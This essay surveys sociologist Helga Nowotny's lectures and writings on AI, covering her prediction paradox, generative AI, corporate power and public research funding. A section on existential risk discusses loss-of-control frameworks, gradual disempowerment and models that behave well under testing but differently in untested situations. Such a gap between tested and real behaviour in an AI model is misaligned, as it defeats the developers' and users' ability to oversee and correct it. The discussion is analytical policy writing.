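# Helga Nowotny's lectures, interviews and essays on AI since 2021

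## Who Helga Nowotny is, and her argument about prediction and trust

Helga Nowotny is an Austrian sociologist of science. She was President of the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's agency for funding basic research, from 2010 to 2013, and since 2021 she has written and lectured widely on artificial intelligence (AI). Her main work on the subject is the book *In AI We Trust* (2021), which deals with predictive algorithms, programs that use past data to estimate what will probably happen or what someone will probably do. Her central claim, the prediction paradox, is that people use AI to gain control over the future, but acting on its predictions reduces their influence over it.

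Nowotny grew up in Vienna, earned a doctorate in law there in 1959 and became an assistant professor of criminal law and criminology. She then went with her husband to New York, where her legal training was of little use. She recalled in *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (2022) that she decided overnight to study sociology at Columbia University. Her teachers were Paul Lazarsfeld, a pioneer of quantitative social research, and Robert Merton, the founder of the sociology of science. She defended her thesis in Lazarsfeld's living room because protesters had occupied the university building.

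Back in Vienna, she ran a research centre affiliated with the United Nations from 1974 to 1987, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), and did her academic work in what she called her spare time. She worked in science and technology studies, then a new field, which examines how researchers produce knowledge and how technologies and societies shape one another. She became a professor in Vienna in 1987 and at ETH Zurich in 1996. Her CV says her ERC presidency ended in December 2014, but her homepage gives 2013, the year the EU research programme of the time ended. Before she turned to AI, she had long studied the experience of time and the uses of uncertainty, and she brought both subjects to her work on AI.

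Apart from the book, her thinking on AI appears in lectures, interviews, short essays and a report to an academy, for audiences that have little in common. Her list of *Invited Lectures* for 2021 includes talks at a humanities school in Singapore, a management conference, the new AI centre of Vienna's technical university and a seminar at the ERC. Early in 2022 she talked to Galina Limorenko, a doctoral candidate in neuroscience, for the New Books Network, and appeared on a podcast called The Deep Dive. The political scientist Barbara Prainsack interviewed her at the Bruno Kreisky Forum in Vienna. In April she introduced the subject to people concerned with work, at the invitation of the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI).

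All of this came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The talks are about AI that scores, ranks and forecasts, with almost nothing on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

### The prediction paradox, step by step

Nowotny repeats in her talks, almost word for word, that people use AI to increase their control over the future, while at the same time its performativity, "the power it has to make us act in the ways it predicts", reduces their agency. The sentence was already in the abstract that the Institute for Human Sciences in Vienna published for her June 2021 lecture. Agency here is the capacity to decide and act for oneself and to answer for the consequences. Performativity is the power of a prediction to change behaviour, and so the outcome it predicts. The sentence combines several claims, some more secure than others.

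Nowotny's argument starts from the fact that a predictive algorithm has only data from the past. Engineers train it on records of what people bought, which patients fell ill or who found a job, and it extends those patterns into the future. As Nowotny told Esposito, there is no data about the future yet. The algorithm's output is therefore a probability, which is useful only to the extent that the future continues to resemble the past.

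She argues that people forget this and treat the output as knowledge. Her essay *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, written for a network of molecular biologists, gives some reasons. Mathematics makes the forecast seem objective. Even experts often cannot see how the program reached its result, and this seems to give the result more authority. In the book, she also suggests that because a forecast reaches people as a personal message about themselves, they trust it even when they distrust the large, impersonal digital system that produced it.

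In a *Montréal Review* essay that shares the book's title (2021), Nowotny distinguishes between well-defined, rule-based domains and social behaviour. In the first group she puts programs that have beaten the best players of chess and Go, outperformed doctors at some kinds of pattern recognition and worked out how proteins fold. When an algorithm predicts social behaviour, she writes, people start to attribute agency to it and to believe that whatever it predicts will come true. Her distinction is roughly right, but rules don't seem to be the basis for it, since reading a scan is not much like playing chess. Chess positions, tumours on a scan and proteins are alike in that a prediction doesn't change them, whereas a prediction about a job applicant may change how the applicant behaves.

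People who believe a forecast adjust to it in advance, and their adjustment can produce the predicted result. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term Nowotny's teacher Merton introduced in 1948. In his example, a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to take out their money, and the bank fails. Nowotny mainly adds that forecasting systems have a wider reach than a rumour about one bank, because they can apply the same expectation to a great many people at once, every day. Astrid Mager (2023) notes in *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft*, a review of the German edition, that these systems then carry any bias in the old data into the future and entrench it.

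For most of history, Nowotny says, people believed that God, the gods or destiny had already settled their future. They began to see it as open and partly theirs to shape only a few centuries ago, as modern science showed what it could do and Enlightenment ideas spread. She called this view one of humanity's greatest social inventions, and she fears that people who live by forecasts will lose it and return to a deterministic worldview. She has a personal connection to this fear through the sociologist Norbert Elias, a Jewish refugee who became her friend in Bielefeld and was the closest thing she had to a role model. Elias held that no law guarantees progress and that societies can slide back into barbarism at any time.

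She connects the fear to her older work on time. In the late 1980s she described an "extended present", in which new technologies bring into the present what had seemed to belong to a distant future. She argues that predictive algorithms extend it further, because people see so much of what is supposedly coming that they feel the future has already arrived. She observes in the book that even a bad forecast can bring relief, because people at least know what to expect.

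Her account of the psychology is plausible, but in the talks she doesn't give enough support for the step from "people adapt to forecasts" to "people believe the future is fixed." Someone can follow a navigation app every morning without becoming a fatalist. She supports this step with historical analogy. Surveys could test whether heavy users of forecasts feel less able to shape their lives, but she cites none in the talks.

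Nowotny places her whole argument inside what she calls co-evolution, an open-ended process in which humans and their machines change each other. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether machines will save or enslave humanity, and she takes neither side.

### A loan and a flood

An invented example shows how the mechanism works and how strong it has to be. A lender offers one-year loans of €10,000 to 1,000 households. At 8% interest, each household would owe €800 on top of the loan, and 50 of them could not pay. Another 50 could pay €800 but not €1,400. The lender doesn't know this. Its model, trained on records from a recession, puts the risk of default at 10%. The lender therefore charges 14% to cover the expected losses, so each household owes €1,400 in interest. One hundred households default, which is exactly the 10% the model predicted.

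If the model had put the risk at 5%, the lender would have charged 8%, 50 households would have defaulted, and that forecast would also have been exactly right. If *d(p)* is the default rate that follows when the lender sets its interest rate by a forecast *p*, then the forecast fulfils itself when *d(p) = p*, which is true here of both 5% and 10%. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find no fault in either. To see the damage, the auditor would need to know what would have happened at the other interest rate, and the lender has no record of that.

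However, a forecast fulfils itself completely only if defaults respond strongly to it. Suppose the gap between €800 and €1,400 contained only 30 households, spread evenly. A forecast of 10% would then produce 8% defaults. If the lender kept updating the model, its forecasts would gradually fall back towards 5%, though the original forecast would still have done harm in the meantime.

Suppose hydrologists forecast that a river will top its banks at midnight and that about 40 of the 2,000 people on the flood plain will drown if everyone stays at home. Nineteen hundred leave, and two people die. The residents' belief in the forecast was as strong as the lender's, and they acted on it as promptly, but their action prevented most of the predicted deaths. (Merton called this a suicidal prophecy.) The river still rose as forecast, because belief doesn't affect a river. The residents had more say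 over their own future than they would have had without the model.

Nowotny knows about such cases. Her chapter in the ETUI's book *Artificial Intelligence, Labour and Society* (2024), which has the same title as her 2022 talk there, mentions that forecasters can now follow a hurricane in real time and give people longer to evacuate, but she doesn't consider what this means for the paradox. One of her favourite examples even works like the flood case. She writes that people believe what algorithms tell them about their health risks and change how they live. But a man who reads that he is likely to develop diabetes and changes his diet makes the forecast less likely to come true, and it would be self-fulfilling only if he gave up.

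The paradox therefore requires more than people believing a prediction and acting on it. The outcome must depend on what they do, and they must treat the forecast as a fact to adapt to, whereas the people on the flood plain treated it as a danger to avert. Sometimes people don't act on a prediction at all. Epidemiologists had long warned of a pandemic, yet governments were still unprepared in 2020, which puzzled Nowotny as she was finishing the book. She wrote that people blindly follow predictions about what they will buy but ignored this one. She concluded that predictions must always be seen in context. That is sensible, but it also makes the paradox much less general than the sentence she repeated in her lectures.

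Nowotny's paradox, that we use AI to gain control and it reduces our agency, also assumes that "we" means the same people both times. In the loan example, the lender gains control and the households lose agency. That may be unjust, but it isn't a paradox, because no one both gains and loses. The households' beliefs also don't matter, since they will still owe €1,400 even if they think the model is rubbish. Nowotny's account of how belief affects people fits someone reading a personal health forecast quite well, but in credit, hiring or policing, the belief that matters is the institution's.

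In both essays, Nowotny says the paradox arises when we forget that humans created the technologies to which we attribute agency. The descriptions of the New Books Network interview and the Vienna conversation include this condition, but the abstract of the 2021 lecture, her remarks to Esposito and the 2024 chapter omit it. The condition makes the loss of agency a mistake that people can correct by remembering that humans made the technologies. Without it, the loss looks inherent in using forecasts.

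The condition seems too weak as a claim about individuals, because a household can remember that engineers built the credit model and still pay 14%. It works better as a claim about what a society remembers. The Austrian employment service, AMS, introduced an algorithm that sorted job-seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work. According to Mager, who had studied the system, the groups received different support, and the sorting led to discrimination against women and people with health impairments, among others. Nowotny says the service was fully transparent about its criteria and promised to look after the weakest group. The public protested anyway, and the service had to withdraw the algorithm. People had remembered that somebody chose the categories and could reverse that choice.

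### Divination, probability and the single case

Elena Esposito, a sociologist at Bielefeld and Bologna who interviewed Nowotny for the journal *Sociologica* in 2022, has her own theory of algorithmic prediction. She holds that algorithms work much as divination did. Nowotny had also made the comparison, citing the diviners of ancient China who held bones over a fire and read the cracks, but mainly to show how old the wish to know the future is. Esposito also argues that divination, which was the technology for dealing with the future for thousands of years, belonged to a world whose future was already settled. Modern societies, in her view, have revived something like divination but also want to keep their future open. She liked the prediction paradox because it captures how people are moving in two incompatible directions and need both.

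Nowotny answered by turning to probability, which divination lacked and which people, in her view, handle badly. She said doctors often don't know how to explain a probability, and the patient leaves the office shattered. Esposito replied that a probability measures what we don't know. Nowotny then said, "Probabilities never can tell you anything about one individual." Esposito said that algorithms seem to. Nowotny agreed that they seem to, and added that much of social life is predictable, because people are creatures of habit and could hardly live together otherwise. Esposito responded that algorithms do work with data about individuals and do make predictions about them, but the predictions are not necessarily right.

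Esposito's argument is stronger. If Nowotny's "never" were correct as it stands, no one would have a reason to buy insurance. A household can use a 10% risk of default to decide whether to borrow, even though it can't learn from that figure whether it will be among the 100 that default or the 900 that don't. The figure also depends on whom the analyst compares the household with. If tenants default at 10% and nurses at 4%, a nurse who rents has no single correct risk until someone decides which comparison to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. With more data, the analyst can use a narrower comparison group but still needs one.

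Nowotny had made the point more carefully in her essay for the biologists. Older statistics openly described averages and social groups. A predictive algorithm addresses its result to one person, as an oracle did, so that person easily forgets that the result is a probability. Mager's review makes explicit that the algorithm analyzes groups and finds correlations that may have nothing to do with the individual case.

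### Trust, and when it is misplaced

The title of the book plays on the motto on American banknotes. In the introduction, Nowotny describes trust in AI as a bet on the future that people make despite knowing there are reasons for distrust, not as mere superstition. They treat their devices cheerfully, almost like new relatives, but remain uneasy about the corporations behind them. She does not object to trusting a weather forecast, whose makers find out within days whether they were right.

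Nowotny argues that people misplace their trust when they stop asking what kind of thing they are trusting, and take a probability for a fact or a pattern in old records for knowledge of a person. *Reboot AI with human values*, Reema Patel's review of the book in *Nature*, picks out a more practical version of this mistake, in which institutions use AI on the simple assumption that it "works", without checking. Checking is good advice, but the loan example shows its limits, because a lender who checked would find that the forecast had been exactly right. Checking accuracy is enough for hurricane forecasts, but when a forecast helps to produce its own outcome, accuracy is no longer a reason to trust it. Someone has to act differently in some of the cases and see what happens.

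Nowotny wants people to understand the limits of AI and to have the courage to embrace uncertainty. She sums this up as "future needs wisdom", the last line of a haiku she wrote on the flight home from a conference on AI. The organisers had a program write a haiku for each discussion group, and she wrote her own because she was dissatisfied with her group's.

Noreen Herzfeld, in a review that shares the book's title, *In AI We Trust*, agrees with Nowotny that current attempts to put ethics into AI reduce it to a checklist. She finds Nowotny's call for an AI that embraces ambiguity and draws on the humanities reasonable, even vital, but says Nowotny is vague about how anyone would bring it about. Herzfeld asks how a program could embrace ambiguity and stay useful, and whose cultural heritage it should embody, given that AI already leans heavily towards the West. In her view, the book does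 not offer much of an alternative.

The best reply is in a passage from the book quoted in openDemocracy's essay *The “future needs wisdom”*. Nowotny writes that a machine-learning system ultimately maximises a single quantity and cannot handle ambiguity. Political decisions usually trade off aims that have no common measure. If that is so, the institutions that use the program have to provide the room for ambiguity, and Herzfeld's question about how to get it into the software matters much less. Herzfeld's broader complaint still stands, because institutions need instructions too. The 2024 chapter answers a little of it. Nowotny calls for regulation and for human values in the design of technology, and warns that injustice will become ingrained where people have no institutional way to appeal to human judgement. Such an appeal would be valuable to a household facing 14% interest, but she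 does not say who should hear it, or on what grounds that person could overrule a forecast that has been right every year.

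## Her response to generative AI since ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Nowotny had to extend her argument about forecasts to programs that hold conversations. She did this mostly in three texts from 2023. In the spring she wrote a foreword for *Die KI sei mit euch*, the German edition of *In AI We Trust*. In the second half of the year she finished *AI as an Agent of Change* (2023), a report for the KVAB, the Flemish academy of sciences and arts. The third text, "The Re-enchanted Universe of AI: The Place for Human Agency", is a chapter in *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), a textbook edited by Hannes Werthner, Carlo Ghezzi and colleagues. Digital humanism is a movement centred on Vienna that wants human values and democratic institutions to shape digital technology.

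The prediction paradox still appears in the academy report and the chapter, but only in a few lines. Most of her writing that year is about how people treat a machine that talks, and whether anyone controls it.

### A trial without a protocol

Nowotny objected first to the way the companies launched the technology. In the foreword, she wrote that ChatGPT gained more than a million users within a week, and that these users gave valuable feedback on everything that could go wrong, though nobody had told them they were taking part in a trial. Microsoft, which she calls OpenAI's owner although it was an investor, gained a head start that forced its competitors to follow. The Digital Humanism Initiative (2023), a group based in Vienna, made the same charge in a statement that March. Nowotny presented the statement in a lecture with George Metakides, who writes on democracy and digital technology.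 Nowotny (2025) repeated the charge two and a half years later in *Bringing back friction*.

The complaint about consent is weak if taken literally. Most early users signed up out of curiosity, and nobody could have obtained consent from every teacher whose essay assignments stopped working that winter. Nobody asked sixteenth-century Europeans to consent to the printing press either.

Nowotny's better complaint in the same foreword is that the trial had no approval procedure, no protocol for limiting harm while it was running, and no transparency. Regulators demand all of these for new medicines, along with patients' consent. She doubts that ordinary law can provide these safeguards for AI, because legislation always lags behind technology. She suggests that it may take entirely new institutions and lawmaking that keeps adjusting to what people experience with AI.

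### From clay tablets to ChatGPT

For the academy report, Nowotny took her title and starting point from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, whose *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* traced printing's effects on European religion, science and politics. Nowotny is careful with the word "agent", pointing out that Chinese printers used woodblocks in the ninth century and that Koreans had movable metal type well before Gutenberg. The European press also needed financiers, workshops, eager readers and elites who saw some use in it.

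She then places AI in a longer history of people moving "knowledge operations" from their heads into technology. Writing took over storage. Rulers used it mainly for taxation and trade, a small elite of priests and scribes controlled it, and Plato complained that people would lose their memories. Printing took over distribution, which let scattered readers compare identical copies, correct them and combine what they found. She sees the telegraph, radio and television as only a prelude. Nowotny argues that with generative AI, people have handed over the production of knowledge itself, and she expects the effects to be orders of magnitude larger. She also finds it ironic that a history that began with the move from speech to writing has led partly back to speech, because users now need to know how to hold a conversation with a machine.

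The sequence simplifies the history. Nowotny herself says that mathematics as we know it is inconceivable without written symbols, so writing had already changed how people produced knowledge. Generative AI does differ from writing, though, because it can produce sentences that no person wrote.

Her use of the word "knowledge" is harder to defend. She concedes that a language model uses probabilities to extrapolate from old material, and says that whether its answers are correct or made up "is another matter". But a new sentence is not knowledge until someone has established that it is true, so the knowledge comes from whoever checks the sentence rather than from the model.

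This objection was especially strong in 2023, when Nowotny was also telling audiences how little chatbots could do. The slides of her March lecture, Nowotny and Metakides (2023), *ChatGPT and a possible new online world*, describe the system as having "No understanding of questions, answers or facts. No reasoning". In the foreword she wrote that generative AI could not think, understand, argue with abstract concepts or name its sources. Those statements are out of date now that chatbots search the web and link to what they find, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The list was already going out of date as she wrote it. In the same foreword she reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March, did mathematics at a level most people can only dream of.

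She had hedged, though, adding "not yet" in the foreword and describing researchers in the textbook chapter as divided over whether language models understand language or only master its form. She thought the models might turn out to have a new, non-human kind of understanding. She also warned that people who move the goalposts in contests between humans and AI only let AI score more goals. Her historical claim has aged much better than her list of shortcomings. The two conflicted in 2023, because a system that cannot reason is unlikely to take over the production of knowledge. Her complaint that chatbots make things up has lasted best, and she repeated it in 2025.

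### Digital Others

Nowotny calls AI systems that people treat as if they were persons "digital Others". She explains this habit with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. People work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then expect it to do whatever would serve those wants. A chess player does this when she assumes that the computer she is playing against "wants" to save its queen, and her prediction will usually be right whether or not the program wants anything.

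Dennett offered the intentional stance as a method that works, but Nowotny is more interested in how companies exploit it. She thinks it is relatively harmless to speak to a coffee machine as if it were refusing to cooperate, but chatbot designers have their products use "I" and emotional language to simulate a person. She mentions a Belgian man who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and writes that the agency he attributed to it apparently contributed to his decision. In the textbook chapter, she asks students whether it would be enough for a chatbot to remind users that it is only an artificial agent. Her own argument suggests that it wouldn't, since people keep responding to the machine as a person even when they know what it is.

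This gap between what people know and how they respond led her to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins and his posthumous book *The New Science of the Enchanted Universe* (2022). For most of history, according to Sahlins, people shared their world with gods, ghosts and the souls of plants and animals, which he called "meta-persons". These took part in hunting, gardening, childbirth, war and the repair of a canoe. They could lie, cheat and quarrel like humans, but they were immortal, and people sought their goodwill through ritual. About 2,500 years ago, some societies began to place the higher powers in a separate realm above the human world. Sahlins rejected the modern assumption that earlier peoples "only believed" in their spirits and really knew better. Nowotny thinks that experience with AI should make people less condescending, because users who know that an algorithm extrapolates from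 old data still feel that it understands them better than they understand themselves.

She concedes that there are stark differences. In the old cosmos, humans and nature depended on each other, whereas modern societies plunder nature while building a virtual world meant to make people crave more. She says she isn't predicting a return to the world of our ancestors. She identifies the meta-persons of the present as the large corporations, the human agents behind the machinery, rather than the chatbots.

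If the corporations are the meta-persons, the comparison changes considerably, because a corporation, unlike a forest spirit, can be taken to court and has a legal duty to answer. A chatbot is then more like an idol through which priests speak, and the sensible response is to regulate the corporations. Nowotny also departs from Sahlins, who argued that outsiders should not explain the spirits away as convenient fantasies. In the academy report, she calls the feeling of being with a thinking creature "a dangerously compelling illusion", though she can still use his work to show how natural that feeling is.

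### What people think they control

From April 2023 to March 2024, Nowotny lectured on "the illusion of control" in Rome, Stockholm, Santander, Zurich, Munich, Paris and elsewhere. The phrase covers several claims that are easy to confuse.

One of these illusions, the belief that AI gives people control of the future, was already in the book. In *Bringing back friction*, Nowotny calls it an illusion that AI will enable us to control our lives and the challenges we face, and says that talk of superintelligence encourages this illusion. Someone could hold it even about a program that worked perfectly and obeyed every command.

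In the foreword, Nowotny treats the belief that AI is under control as the latest case of an old mistake, since every technology tempts people to think they control it. It took a long time and many conflicts before industrial machines were considered reasonably safe. Aviation, medicines and nuclear power have their own rules, and people repeatedly found out afterwards that these needed fixing. She argues that AI is harder to control because experts cannot explain how a large model reaches its results and the owners keep data and algorithms secret. When the public demands more safety, she notes, companies perversely become even more secretive, on the grounds that openness would help people who want to exploit weaknesses.

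The announcement of her Rome talk, Auditorium Parco della Musica's *The illusion of control* (2023), presents two possibilities, that we are losing control over machines or that we are trapped in an illusion of control. These can't both be true, because people can't lose control they never had. The description of her Paris residency, IEA de Paris' *AI and the illusion of control* (2024), raises the question of whether control is passing to Big Tech. This is a different worry, because it would mean that control exists but the wrong people have it.

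Nowotny's most philosophical version of the problem draws on Giambattista Vico, an Italian thinker of the early eighteenth century. In the abstract of her Munich lecture, *The Illusion of Control*, she cites his principle that we understand only what we make, and asks what happens if we no longer understand a world that we have increasingly made ourselves. GPT-4 doesn't contradict this form of the principle, which makes building a thing necessary for understanding it but not sufficient. Her problem requires the stronger form she gives in the textbook chapter, where the true and the made each entail the other. Engineers made GPT-4 and don't fully understand it, so the stronger form is false.

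Even then, a lack of understanding doesn't settle whether anyone has control. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and they learned to use it fairly safely by observing the effects of different doses. Meteorologists understand hurricanes quite well but can't stop them. Control without understanding depends on whether past tests predict the next case well, and on whether someone can step in when they don't.

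In the announcement of her Zurich lecture, *The Illusion of Control*, Nowotny (2023) asked which kind of control people could regain. One answer, given in the textbook chapter, is clear accountability and responsibility. These would be worth having because a court would know whom to hold liable after an accident and companies would have a reason to be careful, but they would not by themselves make a system do what its makers intend.

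### Existential risk and the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it, most famously Elon Musk. Nowotny's view of the letter hardened within months. In the foreword she considered a moratorium hardly realistic but found many of the reasons for it sensible, and she asked who could object to a delay that would make AI safer and more transparent. She reported the criticism that the letter was full of hype. She also asked, without answering, whether the people who spread fears of losing control had an interest in distracting everyone from nearer threats.

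In July the Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) said in a collective statement that concern about an existential threat should not distract from immediate dangers. By the time Nowotny finished the academy report, which cites an article from the end of that month, she no longer left the question open. She quotes the letter's warning about digital minds that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control" and calls it "an irresponsible use of hype" that only distracts the public.

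In October 2025 she wrote that it is "a willful distraction" for AI companies to warn that a future AI might wipe out humanity while they continue to build it. She thinks this outcome is unlikely, and she regards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans across all cognitive tasks, as a Silicon Valley obsession without a clear definition.

She attacks the letter's sentence but agrees with much of it. In the academy report, a page before the attack, she describes AI as a machine "over which we do not have full control". Just before the attack, she says that even the best experts admit they don't fully understand what language models do. So she must be objecting to the word "minds", or to the idea that the lack of control could become catastrophic.

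She has a decent case for putting AI's present harms ahead of the extinction scenario. People are already losing work to AI and being deceived by deepfakes, while the extinction scenario, as she described it in 2023, is distant and hypothetical, and politicians have limited attention. AI companies also benefit from the scenario, because it makes their products look immensely powerful and supports their claim that only they can keep AI in check. Anyone who fears that machines will escape human command could start with what armies are doing now. Crewless warships and self-directed drone swarms worry her far more than AGI. One question in the Paris description of her project is whether people "over-delegate" when they install command and control systems in autonomous weapons.

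The argument from corporate interest is the weakest part of this. It may explain why a company issues a warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. It fits the pause letter particularly badly, since a pause would have cost the leading laboratories money. The letter's signatories included Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype. Nowotny had moderated his Vienna talk on ChatGPT that same month.

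She also points out that machines depend on people for energy, maintenance and repairs, and compares them to viruses, which cannot replicate without a host cell. The comparison is not reassuring, because viruses have killed many millions of their hosts despite depending on them.

The strongest reply to her doesn't depend on AGI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to be able to choose and revise their goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and a system whose parts work toward compatible ends. Any of these can fail with AI far below superintelligence, and people can lose control even if the AI doesn't gain it.

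Nowotny would rather discuss weapons than loss of control, but under the definition that Chin and colleagues propose, those weapons are an example of loss of control. If a drone swarm picks a target in two seconds and the officer in charge needs thirty seconds to review it, the officer still has the authority to stop an attack, and perhaps a button, but every intervention comes too late. This can happen even if nothing in the swarm thinks or wants anything.

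Chin and colleagues' definition is very broad. They use it to explain why a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry. A concept that covers both him and the end of humanity is little help in judging how likely that second outcome is. But it does undermine the choice Nowotny keeps offering between present harms and a future loss of control, because the present harms can grow. Chin and colleagues discuss work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on how this might happen gradually, as economies, cultures and states come to depend less on people and drift away from what people want.

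How bad it could get depends partly on whether developers can make a model behave well in situations they haven't tested. They try to do this with alignment training, which rewards or teaches behaviour that fits human intentions and values, but they can train and test the model on only some situations. Results from a thousand patients taking aspirin are a fairly good guide to the next thousand, but a model that behaves well in the situations its developers tested may behave differently in others. If nobody understands how the model works, nobody can say in advance where that will happen.

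Nowotny had seen part of the problem in 2023, when she wrote in the foreword that alignment still faced technical obstacles and that nobody had settled whose values should count. None of this shows that AI will wipe out humanity, and she may well be right that it won't. But she gives little argument for "unlikely" beyond saying that AI is a tool and still needs people. Her idea of co-evolution doesn't support the claim either, since she insists that the process has no fixed end, and species that evolve together sometimes die out. In *Bringing back friction*, not long after dismissing the companies' warnings, she asks who will control AGI once someone has achieved it, which is very close to the question in the pause letter.

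## Corporate power, public research and the role of Europe

When Nowotny asks who controls AI, she usually has a handful of companies in mind. She starts her argument with computing power and ends with the decline of democracy. She set it out most fully in 2023, in the German foreword and the academy report.

Nowotny wrote in the foreword that no university has the computing capacity or the data of the large corporations. Companies also hire the best researchers early, so some universities have trouble recruiting professors and fear for the quality of their teaching. As a result, companies can increasingly decide which problems the field works on. She speaks of an "industrial takeover" of public research. Independent researchers also lack the means to check whether the safety measures that companies announce work.

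Public debate has moved onto platforms whose owners design them for clicks and profit. Anyone can use these platforms to mislead or divide the public. A small elite gains outsized influence over democratic institutions, and the public sphere decays. In the statement on ChatGPT that Nowotny helped to present, the Digital Humanism Initiative wrote that concentrated economic power quickly becomes concentrated political power, and vice versa.

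Her point about checking is partly right. Elephant in the Lab's *There is a model for that* also argues that researchers cannot reproduce a commercial system's results without the data, the training process or the model. They can still ask a finished chatbot ten thousand questions and measure how often it gives dangerous advice, but they can't find out why it does so or whether the company trained it on those questions.

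Regulation can also give researchers access to data, without universities having to outspend companies such as Facebook's owner. In her policy brief on Austrian research, *Weiter machen wie bisher ist keine Option* ("carrying on as before is not an option"), Nowotny (2024) described American colleagues who negotiate laboriously with Big Tech for data. Even when they get a deal, it guarantees neither lasting access nor the freedom to publish. She noted that from February 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act would let researchers use data from large online platforms.

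The claim that platforms weaken democracy has less support. In the academy report, Nowotny cites an article in *Science* about Facebook and the 2020 US election, and writes that users' feeds grow more polarised at each step of the recommendation algorithm. This finding concerns what people see. In the same issue, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment in which some users got a chronological feed for three months, and their attitudes ended up about as polarised as other users'. The experiment was short, but Nowotny has better evidence that platforms sort people than that they turn people against each other. The Digital Humanism Initiative was more careful. It named inequality, globalisation and constitutional weaknesses among the main causes of democratic decline, and called these "closely intertwined" with the role of the platforms.

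### What the 90% measures

Nowotny supports her argument with the figure that 90% of the money for AI research is private. In the academy report, she gave it for research and development in the US and the EU. Two years later, in *Bringing back friction*, she gave it for AI research funding in general. She names no source in either text. Her comparison is clearest in a footnote in the policy brief, where governments in OECD countries pay for about a third of all research and development on average, but for only 10% in AI.

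Suppose companies spend €9 for every public euro. To reach the usual one-third share, governments would have to spend €4.50, or €9 if companies doubled their spending. The public share can hardly have stayed at exactly 10% from 2023 to 2025 unless governments kept pace with companies, and Nowotny says they didn't, so her figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

The private share also depends on what counts as research. A data centre used to answer customers' questions produces no new knowledge, but including it makes the private share much larger. Counting only AI budgets leaves out some of the public contribution, such as the open database of protein structures on which Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2.

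More recent figures measure different things but support the same conclusion. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*, Alek Tarkowski and Felix Sieker count 33 AI models trained at the scale of GPT-4 by June 2025. Only two came from Europe, both from the French company Mistral. Tarkowski and Sieker also report that the EU plans up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, with €20 billion in funding. Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). Neither sum is a research budget, but the comparison makes it unlikely that Nowotny exaggerated the gap.

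### What she means by a public good

Nowotny wants society to treat AI as a public good whose benefits are available to all. Economists use the term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. She cites a position paper by Geoffrey Boulton on science as a public good, and science fits the definition well, since a published theorem doesn't wear out. The same is true of a published AI model, but running it takes chips that someone has to pay for, and a chip that is busy with one person's question can't process another's.

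She also means more by the term than economists do. In the academy report she asks for benefits that reach everyone, for governments and citizens rather than corporations to set the terms on which companies collect data and deliver services, and for more public money for research. She doesn't say which of these should take priority when they conflict.

Public control and open access do conflict. Nowotny reports in the policy brief that in 2023 the Austrian health ministry drafted new rules for two sets of health data and explicitly barred researchers from using the data. State control thus led to less access. By contrast, a company that lets anyone download its model opens access while keeping control over what it builds next.

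Of the three, control seems to matter most to her. She warns that a technology company may offer a public health service AI tools in return for patient data, on terms that leave the service dependent for years. Even if patients benefited and taxpayers funded all of it, the company would still set the terms. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, similarly objects to European policy, arguing that even large investments won't serve the public if they follow a path that is already fixed.

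### Waiting for governments to step in

Nowotny finds some hope in the work of the economic historian Carlota Perez. In Nowotny's summary, every major technological revolution quickly enriched a few entrepreneurs and speculators and widened the gap between winners and losers. Eventually governments had to step in, either to prevent unrest or because they wanted a fairer society.

This history is less reassuring than it seems. Perez generalises from only a handful of revolutions, and in her own account the turn tends to follow a financial crash, such as the one in 1929, which Nowotny leaves out. In the policy brief, Nowotny also cites an estimate that moving from one technological regime to another takes 30 to 50 years, while in the foreword she says that society will have less time to absorb AI than it had to absorb electricity. If both are true, governments may step in long after the companies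 have settled the questions she cares about.

The academy report ends with three recommendations, which went to the Flemish government in the academy's name. One is a public campaign called "AI for citizens – citizens for AI", to help people understand what AI can and can't do and use it for their own benefit. A funded body would coordinate existing projects for three years, with renewal depending on an evaluation. The campaign's aim of improving understanding is slightly at odds with the previous page, where Nowotny rejects the "deficit model", the idea that people resist science because they don't understand it. The Austrian protests against the job-seeker algorithm are a counterexample to that model, because the protesters understood the algorithm well enough to object.

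Nowotny also recommends funding basic AI research the way the ERC does, with researchers choosing their own questions. She thinks that companies favour a narrow search for technical fixes and that the field has dropped promising ideas too early. The history of neural networks, on which today's AI runs, supports her view. Most AI researchers had lost interest in them by the late 1990s, but Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on them, partly with Canadian public money, until companies saw their value. NOMIS Foundation's *Helga Nowotny* lists a later project, which Nowotny co-leads, on "epistemic diversity" in AI, roughly the variety of ideas and methods in the field.

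The same history shows the limits of this kind of funding. Public money helped sustain research on neural networks, but private companies now decide how most people use them. ERC grants are also small by the standards of AI. A typical grant provides €1.5 million to €2.5 million over five years, which pays for a small team with an unusual idea. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. So the recommendation changes who chooses the questions but does little about the shortage of computing power that Nowotny complains of in the same passage.

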